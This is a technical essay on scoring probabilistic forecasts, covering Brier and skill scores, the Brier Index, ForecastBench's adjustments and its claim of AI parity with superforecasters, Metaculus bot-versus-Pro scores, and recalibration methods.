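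An uninformed forecast looks worse on questions with many outcomes if squared errors are added across outcomes, and better if they are averaged. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* adds them, and notes that someone who divides 100% equally among $C$ outcomes scores $(C-1)/C$, which is 0.50 for two outcomes and 0.90 for ten. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* averages them, so the same forecasts would score 0.25 and 0.09.

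Both conventions are proper on every question, because the number of outcomes is fixed in advance and dividing by it multiplies the score by a positive constant. But the constant differs between questions, so dividing changes how much each question counts. Suppose forecaster X has summed scores of 0.2 on a two-outcome question and 0.6 on a ten-outcome question, while Y has 0.4 and 0.3. Y has the better average, 0.35 against 0.40. Dividing each score by the number of outcomes gives X the better average, 0.080 against 0.115.

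### Skill scores

Since Brier scores depend so heavily on how common the event is, researchers often report improvement over a reference forecast. The Brier skill score is

$$\text{BSS}=1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $B_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the score of someone who always states the base rate. A perfect forecaster gets 1, the reference gets 0, and anyone worse than the reference gets a negative number.

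Suppose doctors score 0.15 on patients of whom 50% have a disease, and a model scores 0.08 on patients of whom 10% have it. The reference scores are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the doctors' skill is 0.40 and the model's is 0.11. The doctors therefore have the higher skill score even though their raw score is worse.

Neither says who is better calibrated. With the base rate of the scored cases as the reference, Murphy's decomposition turns the skill score into

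$$\text{BSS}=\frac{\text{resolution}-\text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The doctors' score of 0.40 means that their resolution exceeds their reliability term by 0.10. They could be perfectly calibrated with a resolution of 0.10, or badly calibrated with a reliability term of 0.05 and a resolution of 0.15. The model's difference of 0.01 is also consistent with either perfect or bad calibration.

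The disagreement arises because the doctors and the model saw different patients. If they had seen the same ones, dividing both scores by the same reference couldn't have changed their order. The disagreement can also arise within a single test if an analyst computes skill for each type of question and then averages the results. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but states the base rate on the rest, and scores 0.125 overall. A second forecaster states the base rate on the 5% questions but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.20. The second forecaster's overall score is 0.124, which is very slightly better. But averaging the skill scores for the two groups of questions gives 0.50 for the first forecaster and 0.10 for the second.

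#### Where the reference comes from

Whether the skill score is proper depends on when the reference is fixed. If the base rate comes from earlier data, $B_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant, so the skill score is one minus a positive constant times the Brier score, and honest reporting remains the best strategy. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that researchers usually compute the base rate from the outcomes they are scoring, and then the argument fails because the denominator is random and depends on the same events as the numerator.

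With ten events, the reference is 0.25 if five occur but 0.09 if nine do, so the same squared error lowers the score almost three times as much when nine occur. Suppose a forecaster thinks each of the ten events has an independent 70% chance. Errors count more when nearly all or nearly none of the events occur, and this forecaster thinks nearly all is much more likely than nearly none. The forecaster's best report is therefore about 73%. This excludes the cases where all or none of the events occur, because the reference is then zero and the score is undefined. With 100 events, the best report falls to about 70.4%.

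Murphy's *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973) found that a skill score computed over a whole collection of forecasts is improper, but approximately strictly proper for collections of 100 or more. A skill score computed separately for each forecast may encourage considerable hedging. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

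Whether a skill score rewards honest probabilities therefore depends on its formula. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events to AI agents, proves that its Brier skill score is strictly proper on each question. The proof also covers agents that list only some of the possible outcomes and give them probabilities that add up to less than one. The remaining probability counts as belonging to the unlisted outcomes.

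A reference computed from the scored outcomes is also slightly unfair to forecasters, because nobody could have known that base rate beforehand. For ten independent events, each with a 50% chance, the reference scores 0.225 on average, while a forecaster who always states the correct 50% scores 0.25. This bias, too, shrinks as the number of events grows.

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score of the usual kind, an average of separate penalties for each forecast, gives every uninformed forecast the same expected score. An uninformed forecast can therefore have nonzero skill, however large the sample. Suppose the base rate is 10%. Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who always says 10% must have a better expected score than one who always says 20%, although neither can tell one case from another. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.10, so the second has a skill of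 −0.11 relative to the first. A doctor with some ability to tell patients apart could get the same −0.11 by overstating everyone's risk, so negative skill may reflect only poor calibration.

### The Brier Index

Kučinskas and colleagues proposed the Brier Index, the square-root conversion mentioned earlier, because readers find it hard to interpret a score measured in squared probabilities:

$$\text{Brier Index}=(1-\sqrt{B})\times100$$

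A forecaster with perfect foresight would have an index of 100. The superforecasters' index of 70.6 is what someone would get by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. The index differs from the percentage of correct forecasts. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51.

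In the original post, Kučinskas and colleagues wrote that the index is strictly proper because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score. A reader objected that transformations of the form $aB+b$ keep the score strictly proper but not all monotonic transformations do, and that on one question the index reduces to absolute error. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed, and the team withdrew the claim in March 2026.

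The reader was right, and the arithmetic is short. On one question, the index is simply the probability given to what happened, as a percentage. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so gets 70 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3, for an expected index of

$$0.7\times70+0.3\times30=58$$

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely but reports 100% expects to score 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 70. For any belief above 50%, the expected index rises with the report, so the best report is always 100%. If a calibrated forecaster followed this incentive on many events they believed were 70% likely, they would report 100% for events that happen 70% of the time, and so be overconfident by 30 points.

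*Properization* (2018) describes a general method for repairing improper scores. Before a forecast is scored, the method replaces it with the report that would be best for someone who held that belief. For absolute error, this turns any forecast above 50% into 100% and any forecast below 50% into 0%. The repaired score is proper because forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but it isn't strictly proper because 51% and 99% get the same score. It only counts right and wrong calls, so it doesn't measure calibration.

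#### What averaging does to the incentive

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, averages the Brier scores of all the questions and then takes the square root once, instead of taking the root of each question's score. This leaves forecasters much less to gain from exaggeration. The table gives the best probability to report for someone who believes that each of several independent events has a 70% chance.

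| Questions averaged before taking the root | Report that maximizes the expected index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% |
| 10 | about 72% |
| 100 | about 70.2% |
| 500 | about 70.04% |

For larger numbers of questions, the best report is approximately

$$q+\frac{q-0.5}{N}$$

so doubling the number of questions halves the exaggeration. This happens because the average Brier score varies less and less by chance as $N$ grows, and over a narrow range a square root is nearly a straight line. Kučinskas and colleagues ran the ten-question case themselves and found the best report very close to the truth. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, so the remaining incentive there is negligible.

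The result requires the questions to be reasonably independent. A hundred questions that all depend on who wins one election would behave much like a single question, and the best report would again be close to 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that many forecasting questions are related, but designed the benchmark to cover many subjects and time horizons.

Whether the index rewards honest probabilities depends more on the order of rescaling and averaging than on the number of questions. If an organizer computes the index on each question and then averages, the result is a rescaled average of absolute errors. The best strategy is then to report 100% for every 70% belief, even with a million questions. Training a model with the index of each answer as its reward would create the same incentive.

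### Averaging indices can reverse a ranking

Taking the root at the end also preserves the ranking. Applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's overall score can't change their order, so the leaderboard ranks forecasters the same way by Brier Index as by Brier score. Averaging several indices can change the ranking. Consider two forecasters, each with separate Brier scores on two equal-sized sets of questions.

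| Forecaster | Brier, set 1 | Brier, set 2 | Average Brier | Index, set 1 | Index, set 2 | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.100 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

D is more accurate by the Brier score, but C has the higher average index. The square root stretches differences near zero, so C gains more from its excellent first set than it loses on its poor second one. Taking the root after averaging puts D ahead, with 69.2 to C's 68.4.

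This could easily affect a comparison between experts and a model. Suppose C's two scores belong to two doctors who answered the same questions, and that the doctors' average Brier score and a model's Brier score on those questions are both 0.10. If an analyst computes an index for each doctor and averages the two, the doctors get 70.0 and the model gets 68.4. The doctors gain 1.6 points only because their Brier scores differ from each other. Computing the index from the doctors' average Brier score avoids this.

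### A parity date that moved with the scale

The index also changes the apparent size of a gap. Lowering the Brier score by 0.017 adds about 1.7 index points for a forecaster who starts at 0.25. At the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard in early 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best models had 0.103, and the same difference came to 2.7 points. Steady improvement in the Brier score therefore looks like accelerating improvement on the index.

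The choice of scale can affect projections. When Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' Brier scores over time, it reached the superforecasters' level in March 2027 (95% confidence interval February 2026 to January 2028). A straight line through the same models' indices, based on the same forecasts, reached it in May 2027 (April 2026 to May 2028).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports Brier scores of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 0.102 for Grok 4.20 a year later, with superforecasters another 0.017 ahead. At 0.015 a year, closing the gap would take 13.6 months. On the index, the models rose from 65.8 to 68.1 and the target is 70.8, so closing the gap at that yearly gain would take 14.7 months. The index gives a later date because steady improvement in the Brier score produces accelerating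 gains on the index, which a straight-line projection leaves out.

Kučinskas and colleagues call the shift a modeling artifact and say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on either scale. The two-month shift is also small compared with the intervals, which are about two years wide. The institute's earlier projection, made with Brier scores, was November 2026, so the estimate had already moved by four months without any change of scale.

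Anyone extending these trends should check the units. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the leaderboard's data file switched from Brier scores to the index on March 4, 2026, with no change to the column names. A plot of the whole file would show scores jumping from around 0.1 to around 70. Lower scores are better before the switch, and higher scores are better after it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, eight months before the parity date projected from Brier scores and ten months before the one projected from the index, but within both projections' intervals.

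## Adjusted and relative scores in forecasting contests between people and AI

The parity claim of July 2026 compares AI systems with superforecasters who made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions. Raw Brier scores can't support this comparison because they depend heavily on which events a forecaster had to predict.

Dominus recomputed ForecastBench's scores from its public files in August 2026. Market prices had a Brier score of 0.1003 on the 57 resolved prediction-market questions that the superforecasters had answered, and about 0.077 on the benchmark's whole pool of such questions. A model that scored 0.080 on the whole pool would therefore look better than the superforecasters, who scored 0.083 on their 57 questions, even though the model would have done slightly worse than the market and the superforecasters did much better than it.

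According to *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), most research on AI forecasting still reports raw Brier scores or accuracy against a crowd. One of its examples is Lu (2025), who reports that a frontier model had a better Brier score than a human crowd but fell short of superforecasters. That result shows the model forecast better than the crowd only if both scores come from the same questions. Otherwise, the scores could differ as much as the market's two scores, 0.077 and 0.1003, without any difference in skill.

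### Linking people and models that never met

ForecastBench asks 500 new yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data on subjects such as inflation, stock prices and armed conflict. The other half, market questions, come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. About 40 superforecasters took part once, on July 21, 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge this in *How well can large language models predict the future* and describe the comparison between the two as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models."

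For dataset questions, the extrapolation uses a two-way fixed-effects model. If $B_{fi}$ is the squared error of forecaster $f$ on question $i$, the model is

$$B_{fi}=\alpha_f+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{fi}$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the forecaster's general inaccuracy, $\gamma_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $\varepsilon_{fi}$ is whatever remains. The estimates come from forecasters whose questions overlap. Here is a small invented case, with average Brier scores.

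| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | did not answer |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Newer model | did not answer | 0.08 |

The newer model has a better raw score than the superforecasters. But the older model scored 0.04 better on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 questions, so the 2026 questions were apparently easier by that amount. After adjusting for this, the newer model would have scored about 0.12 on the 2024 questions, 0.02 worse than the superforecasters.

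This only works if the older model forecasts equally well in both years. Suppose outdated knowledge made its score on the 2026 questions 0.01 worse. Then those questions were actually 0.05 easier, and the newer model is 0.03 behind. Outdated models in the middle of the chain therefore make newer ones look better than they are. To limit this, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after that model's training cutoff. This makes the chain longer, because no single model can connect July 2024 with mid-2026. The link needs at least two overlapping models, and errors can build up from one to the next.

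In the Forecasting Research Institute's own simulations, which Dominus summarizes, difficulty-adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Comparing adjusted scores is clearly better than comparing raw ones, but it is still a weaker way to compare people and AI than giving them the same questions.

### How a lead over the market becomes an index of 75.6

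Market questions have a simpler adjustment, in which a question's difficulty is the market's own penalty on it. If $p_i$ is the forecast, $m_i$ the market price on the day forecasts were due and $y_i$ the outcome, the adjusted score on a question is

$$(p_i-y_i)^2-(m_i-y_i)^2$$

A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market, even if both forecasts were poor. For example, if the market gave 90% to something that didn't happen, its penalty was 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% has a penalty of 0.64, and so gets a score of 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17.

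The superforecasters' published index takes three steps. Subtracting the market's Brier score from theirs on the 57 questions gives

$$0.0830-0.1003=-0.0173$$

The benchmark then adds an anchor, which is the market's average penalty over the whole pool of questions:

$$-0.0173+0.076935=0.059635$$

This is an estimate of what the superforecasters would have scored on the whole pool if they had kept the same lead over the market. The last step is the Brier Index conversion:

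$$(1-\sqrt{0.059635})\times100\approx75.6$$

Bastani and colleagues describe the subtraction in their account of the method. Dominus found the anchor by reading the benchmark's public code and its daily file of question difficulties. Dominus also worked backwards from the published leaderboard and got an anchor of 0.0768, close to the 0.076935 in the file.

### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

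In April 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3. By August the index had fallen to 75.6, although nobody had changed a forecast.

| Date | Score relative to the market | Anchor | Sum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2026 | −0.0173 | 0.0561 | 0.0388 | 80.3 |
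| August 10, 2026 | −0.0173 | 0.0768 | 0.0595 | 75.6 |

The anchor rose by 37% because the market did worse on the pool of resolved questions as the pool grew. Everyone on the market leaderboard gets the same anchor on the same day, so the change doesn't affect their ranking. But comparing indices from different dates can be very misleading. On the August leaderboard, Cassi AI's forecasting system was a point ahead of the superforecasters, even though its index of 76.6 was lower than the 80.3 they had in April.

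A Brier score converted back from an index still depends on the index's anchor. In April, Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI's 75.8 into Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. With the August anchor instead of April's, the same forecasts give 0.060 and 0.079, and the AI's error is 33% larger. The superforecasters' actual Brier score on the questions they answered was 0.083, higher than either converted score. The difference between the superforecasters and the AI, about 0.020, is the same with either anchor, so it is the safer number to quote.

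The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on harder questions, but Dominus found that when the market's penalty rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067. On average, then, forecasters gain ground where the market does badly. To check whether the superforecasters had benefited from this, Dominus matched their questions to the pool on how close the market price was to 50%. Their adjusted score hardly changed, moving from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

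That check uses only the market's forecasts from before the outcomes were known. Measured against the outcomes, the market did worse on the superforecasters' questions than on the pool (0.1003 against 0.0769), and the average forecaster would gain about 0.008 from such a difference. Strong forecasters seem to gain less from hard questions than average ones do, so the superforecasters' benefit is probably smaller, but it could still be a noticeable part of a lead of 0.0173.

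### What copying the market price earns

On the tournament leaderboard, where the parity claim comes from, participants can do fairly well without making their own forecasts. The questions come with the market's price from about ten days before forecasts are due, and participants can submit that price as their forecast.

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the older market price. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the due-date price, which is used for scoring, had 0.0767. The copier therefore does 0.0076 worse than the due-date price. Adding the anchor and converting gives an index of 70.9.

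| Forecasts on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

An index of 68 is less impressive when compared with the fourth row. The baseline models gained about 16 points from being given the price and would have gained more by repeating it unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that copied the price shown.

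Some models stay close to the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues think this explains why it led the other models on market questions even after newer ones had joined. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right." Seeing the price therefore gave the AI systems no special advantage, but the score doesn't measure how well either side forecasts without it.

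Subtracting the market's score from each participant's doesn't penalize copying the market. When participants answered the same questions, the subtraction changes all their scores by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, as Vaticinus Research confirmed in 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems itself, instead measured how much better a statistical model predicts outcomes when given a participant's forecast as well as the market price. Frontier models' forecasts improved the log score by about 0.001 and superforecasters' by about 0.09, which means the statistical model put roughly 0.1% and 9% more probability on what actually happened.

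The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters in a single round, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Systems submitted by outside teams, with research tools and agents, also did somewhat better than plain models, although Vaticinus calls that signal fragile. The parity claim is about this kind of system.

An earlier version of the scoring rewarded copying the crowd even more directly. ForecastBench (2025), a conference presentation by the benchmark's team, explains that market questions were "scored against the crowd forecast" until they resolved. Under that rule, someone who copied a crowd forecast of 80% received a penalty of zero and someone who said 60% received 0.04, regardless of which forecast was closer to the truth. Such a score measures agreement with the crowd and can't measure calibration, because it doesn't use outcomes.

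### The parity claim and the objections to it

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading AI systems were as accurate overall as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

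The tests found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that there is none. The comparison has little human data. Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. On market questions alone, a real gap of 0.017 could easily go undetected in these data, and that is as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best models in early 2026. The overall score gives market questions half the weight, so each of the superforecasters' 57 market questions counts about nine times as much as one of their 521 dataset questions.

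Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. Its lead over the market is 0.0220, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403 that overlaps almost completely with the superforecasters' interval. Copying the market price probably doesn't explain a score that good, since even the price on the due date scores only 72.3. But with 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market significantly when tested alone, but not after this correction.

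The institute itself gave most of the necessary caveats. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, it warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and can be unstable in its early results. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three of them had dropped below by April.

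Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later in July, objected that the institute was comparing steadily improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The objection is partly right, because the adjustment corrects for changes in the questions but can't show how well superforecasters would do in 2026 with better AI tools of their own. On market questions, the comparison also assumes that market prices are equally accurate in both years. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.022 is harder now than it was then, and the comparison is biased against the AI.

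Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts. In an earlier post, it estimated that about eight people forecast each question, compared with at least 16 in its ordinary work, where they also discuss and revise their forecasts. The post cites Good Judgment Project research showing that teams beat individuals. This limits the parity claim, because an AI system that matches the median of superforecasters working alone may still lose to a team of them. ForecastBench has no data on that comparison.

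Good Judgment adds that some of the market questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute had presented market questions as the better test of human-like judgment, so including data questions among them weakens its argument for treating Cassi's lead as a milestone.

The company's evidence that its own forecasters do better is weaker. It describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it. It also notes that superforecasters gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored better. But one success can't show whether their certainty was justified, because anyone who rounds 92% up to 100% will score better most of the time and very badly the rest of the time.

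The institute announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, with new dataset questions and some that ask for quantiles. Fresh human forecasts would let researchers compare people with current AI systems directly on shared questions, instead of linking them through older models. Good Judgment expects that a round with the same design would help only temporarily, until the new human forecasts also became outdated.

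#### Accuracy is not calibration here either

The parity announcement reports accuracy, and says nothing about whether the AI systems or the superforecasters were better calibrated. The adjusted scores can't settle it. When a forecaster and the market face the same questions, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition is the same for both and cancels:

$$B_f-B_m=(\text{reliability}_f-\text{reliability}_m)-(\text{resolution}_f-\text{resolution}_m)$$

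The superforecasters' −0.0173 could come from better calibration, better resolution or both. For calibration alone to explain it, the market's reliability term would have to be at least 0.0173, which means prices that are typically about 13 points off, a very poor result for a market. But with only 57 questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated market would show a reliability term of about that size by chance, so there are too few human market questions to tell.

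The 521 dataset questions are a better basis for measuring calibration. If perfectly calibrated forecasts were spread evenly over ten values, their expected ECE would be about 0.045 with 521 questions and about 0.14 with 57. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts and outcomes, so anyone can compute calibration for both people and AI systems, but a comparison would still have to account for differences in questions and sample sizes.

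### Metaculus scores

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions by running tournaments in which bots and a team of ten selected human forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions in the same period. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots so the bots can't copy them.

Its scores are versions of the log score. On a yes/no question, let $p$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The baseline score compares it with a forecast of 50%:

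$$\text{baseline}=100\log_2\frac{p}{0.5}$$

A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and giving only 25% to what happened scores −100. The peer score compares a forecaster with the other participants instead. With $N$ participants, forecaster $i$ gets

$$\text{peer}_i=\frac{100}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

on a question, and all the participants' peer scores add up to zero. Metaculus normally averages this over the time a question is open. In the bot tournaments it uses the forecasts standing when the question closes, which it calls a spot peer score. The head-to-head score is the same comparison with only two participants, such as the bot team and the Pro team:

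$$H=100\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

Honest reporting is still the best way to raise one's expected score on a question, because forecasters can't change what the others said.

#### The same forecast against different opponents

A forecaster's peer score depends on what the other forecasters predict. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to an event that happens, the baseline score is 68 regardless of the other predictions. The peer score is 47 if everyone else said 50%, and −12 if everyone else said 90%.

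Peer scores from different tournaments are hard to compare because they depend on the opponents. In spring 2026 the best bot averaged 18.9 against other bots, while the combined forecast of ordinary Metaculus users averages 14.8 against those users. The bot isn't necessarily the better forecaster, since the two faced different opponents. Ranks have the same weakness. Metaculus ran a GPT-4o bot with only minor changes through four tournaments, and it fell from 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. It probably fell because the newer bots were better, not because its own forecasting had become much worse.

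If everyone answers every question, adding weak participants raises everybody else's peer score but leaves their order unchanged. But bots often miss questions, and Metaculus discourages this by ranking participants by the sum of their scores. On the spring questions that bots and Pros shared, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, which would have ranked fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth by total score. Its average is also less certain, with an interval from 11 to 35, so neither rank is clearly right.

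### From a gap of 20 points to almost none

An average head-to-head score $H$ converts into a ratio of probabilities, $e^{H/100}$. This is the geometric mean, across questions, of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. Numeric questions use probability densities instead.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.89 |
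| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.91 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.84 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.82 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 1.00 |

On 93 shared questions in the second quarter of 2025, if the Pros gave 70% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 57%. On 99 shared questions in spring 2026, they gave about 69%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies the interval in the last row. That interval is wide enough to include a six-point lead for either the humans or the bots.

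In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that Pros had led the bots in every quarterly competition "by a large margin." That claim became outdated in September, when Metaculus published its spring results as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

Could easier question types explain the change? Bots had done worst on multiple-choice questions in 2025, and there were fewer of these in spring 2026. But if the bots' 2025 scores on each type of question are averaged using the spring mix, the gap only shrinks from 20.0 to about 18.7 points. Most of the improvement must come from something else, such as better bots or differences between questions of the same type. (Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside a question's permitted range, so bots escape the penalty for their very worst numbers.)

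#### Why individual rankings favor the humans more

According to Metaculus, the team scores for spring were almost level, even though nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the individual results. The individual results alone would suggest that the Pros had won easily.

This is partly because combining forecasts helped the bots. The best single bot was 4.5 points behind the Pro team, while most teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. The Pros had less to gain from combining their forecasts, probably because they could already read each other's forecasts and comments during the three days that each question was open to them, compared with an hour and a half for the bots.

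Ranks also don't show how close the scores were. The Pro in ninth place averaged 20.6 points and the bot in tenth place averaged 20.5. Each figure has an interval more than 12 points wide. In summer 2026, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, but their team led by a quarter of a point.

The score also depends on which bots represent AI. Metaculus chooses the ten for its bot team by their results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the Pros. Someone could therefore report a clear human victory by counting every bot that entered, or a practical tie in the same tournament by counting only the ten with the best record.

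#### Winning often and losing big

Metaculus's spring analysis compares the two teams' accuracy, not their calibration. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which is relevant to calibration.

More confident forecasts from the Pros would produce this pattern. Suppose the Pros say 95% and the bots say 90% on a set of similar questions. The Pros gain $100\ln(0.95/0.90)=5.4$ points each time the event happens and lose $100\ln(0.10/0.05)=69$ each time it doesn't. The two teams break even if the events happen about 93% of the time. The Pros are then slightly overconfident and the bots slightly underconfident, but the Pros still win on about 93% of the questions.

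The same pattern could arise if both teams were well calibrated and the bots found decisive information that the Pros had missed on a few questions. Average scores can't distinguish these explanations. An analyst would have to measure each team's calibration directly, and the 63 yes/no questions in the spring comparison are too few to do that very precisely.

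## Recalibrating or averaging only one side

Measuring each side's calibration directly can still mislead if only one side's forecasts were recalibrated or combined first. Developers often recalibrate a model's probabilities or average several of its runs before scoring, and researchers often use the median of a group of experts' forecasts instead of the individual forecasts. These steps change calibration, sometimes by more than the difference between the experts and the model.

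### How the common methods work

Temperature scaling fits a single number. A language model choosing among several answers computes a score $z_j$, called a logit, for each one. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$\hat p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and a $T$ below 1 makes it more confident. For a yes/no forecast $p$, the same operation divides the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$. Forecaster B from the first section made 90% forecasts that came true 80% of the time and 10% forecasts that came true 20% of the time. The log odds are 2.197 for 90% and 1.386 for 80%, so a $T$ of 2.197/1.386 = 1.585 corrects B's forecasts exactly.

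Temperature scaling leaves a yes/no forecast of 50% where it is, so it can't fix a forecaster who overstates the chance of everything. Platt scaling adds a second number, $b$, that shifts all the forecasts up or down:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

When $b=0$, this is temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. Psychologists use the same formula to correct human judgments and call it the linear log odds function.

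Isotonic regression assumes only that events with higher forecasts are at least as likely to happen as events with lower forecasts. It replaces the forecasts with the non-decreasing values $m_i$ that minimize $\sum_i(y_i-m_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is the outcome. Suppose someone gives forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to ten events each, of which 6, 8, 6 and 9 happen. More of the 70% events happened than of the 80% events, so the method merges those two groups and gives both their joint rate of 14 in 20. The corrected forecasts are 60%, 70%, 70% and 90%. Merging creates ties, so unlike the other two methods (with a positive $T$ or $a$), isotonic regression can change AUROC.

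All three need past forecasts with known outcomes, and the past questions have to resemble the new ones. Suppose an analyst fits a correction to questions that mostly resolve "No", and the correction lowers 50% forecasts to 20%. If 50% forecasts on the new questions come true half the time, the correction raises their Brier score from 0.25 to 0.34.

The outcomes used for fitting also can't be used for scoring. If a forecaster is already calibrated and the average value of $q(1-q)$ is 0.15, fitting Platt scaling's two parameters to 100 forecasts lowers the Brier score on those forecasts by about 2 × 0.15/100 = 0.003 by fitting noise, and raises the score on new questions by about as much. Isotonic regression overfits more. With one bin per corrected value, its ECE on the data it was fitted to is always zero.

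### A fitted model against unfitted people

Suppose a doctor and a model both give the same forecasts as B on thousands of cases. The developer then fits a temperature on old cases and applies it to the model's forecasts for new ones. If the errors follow the same pattern in both sets, the model's ECE falls from 0.10 to zero. A table of results would show a perfectly calibrated model and a doctor who is off by ten points, even though their original forecasts were identical.

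In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their forecasting system, 539, beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 questions that had already resolved.

| Forecasts | Without Platt scaling | With Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 539 | 0.0999 | 0.0934 |
| Human crowd | 0.0952 | not reported |

These are Brier scores, where lower is better, so the model loses when both sides are raw and wins when only its own forecasts are rescaled. If rescaling the crowd's forecasts improved their score by just 0.0018, the two would tie. I wouldn't call either result a win on 177 questions, and critics also raised more basic problems. The result didn't replicate on another set of questions, and the articles the system retrieved may have revealed some outcomes.

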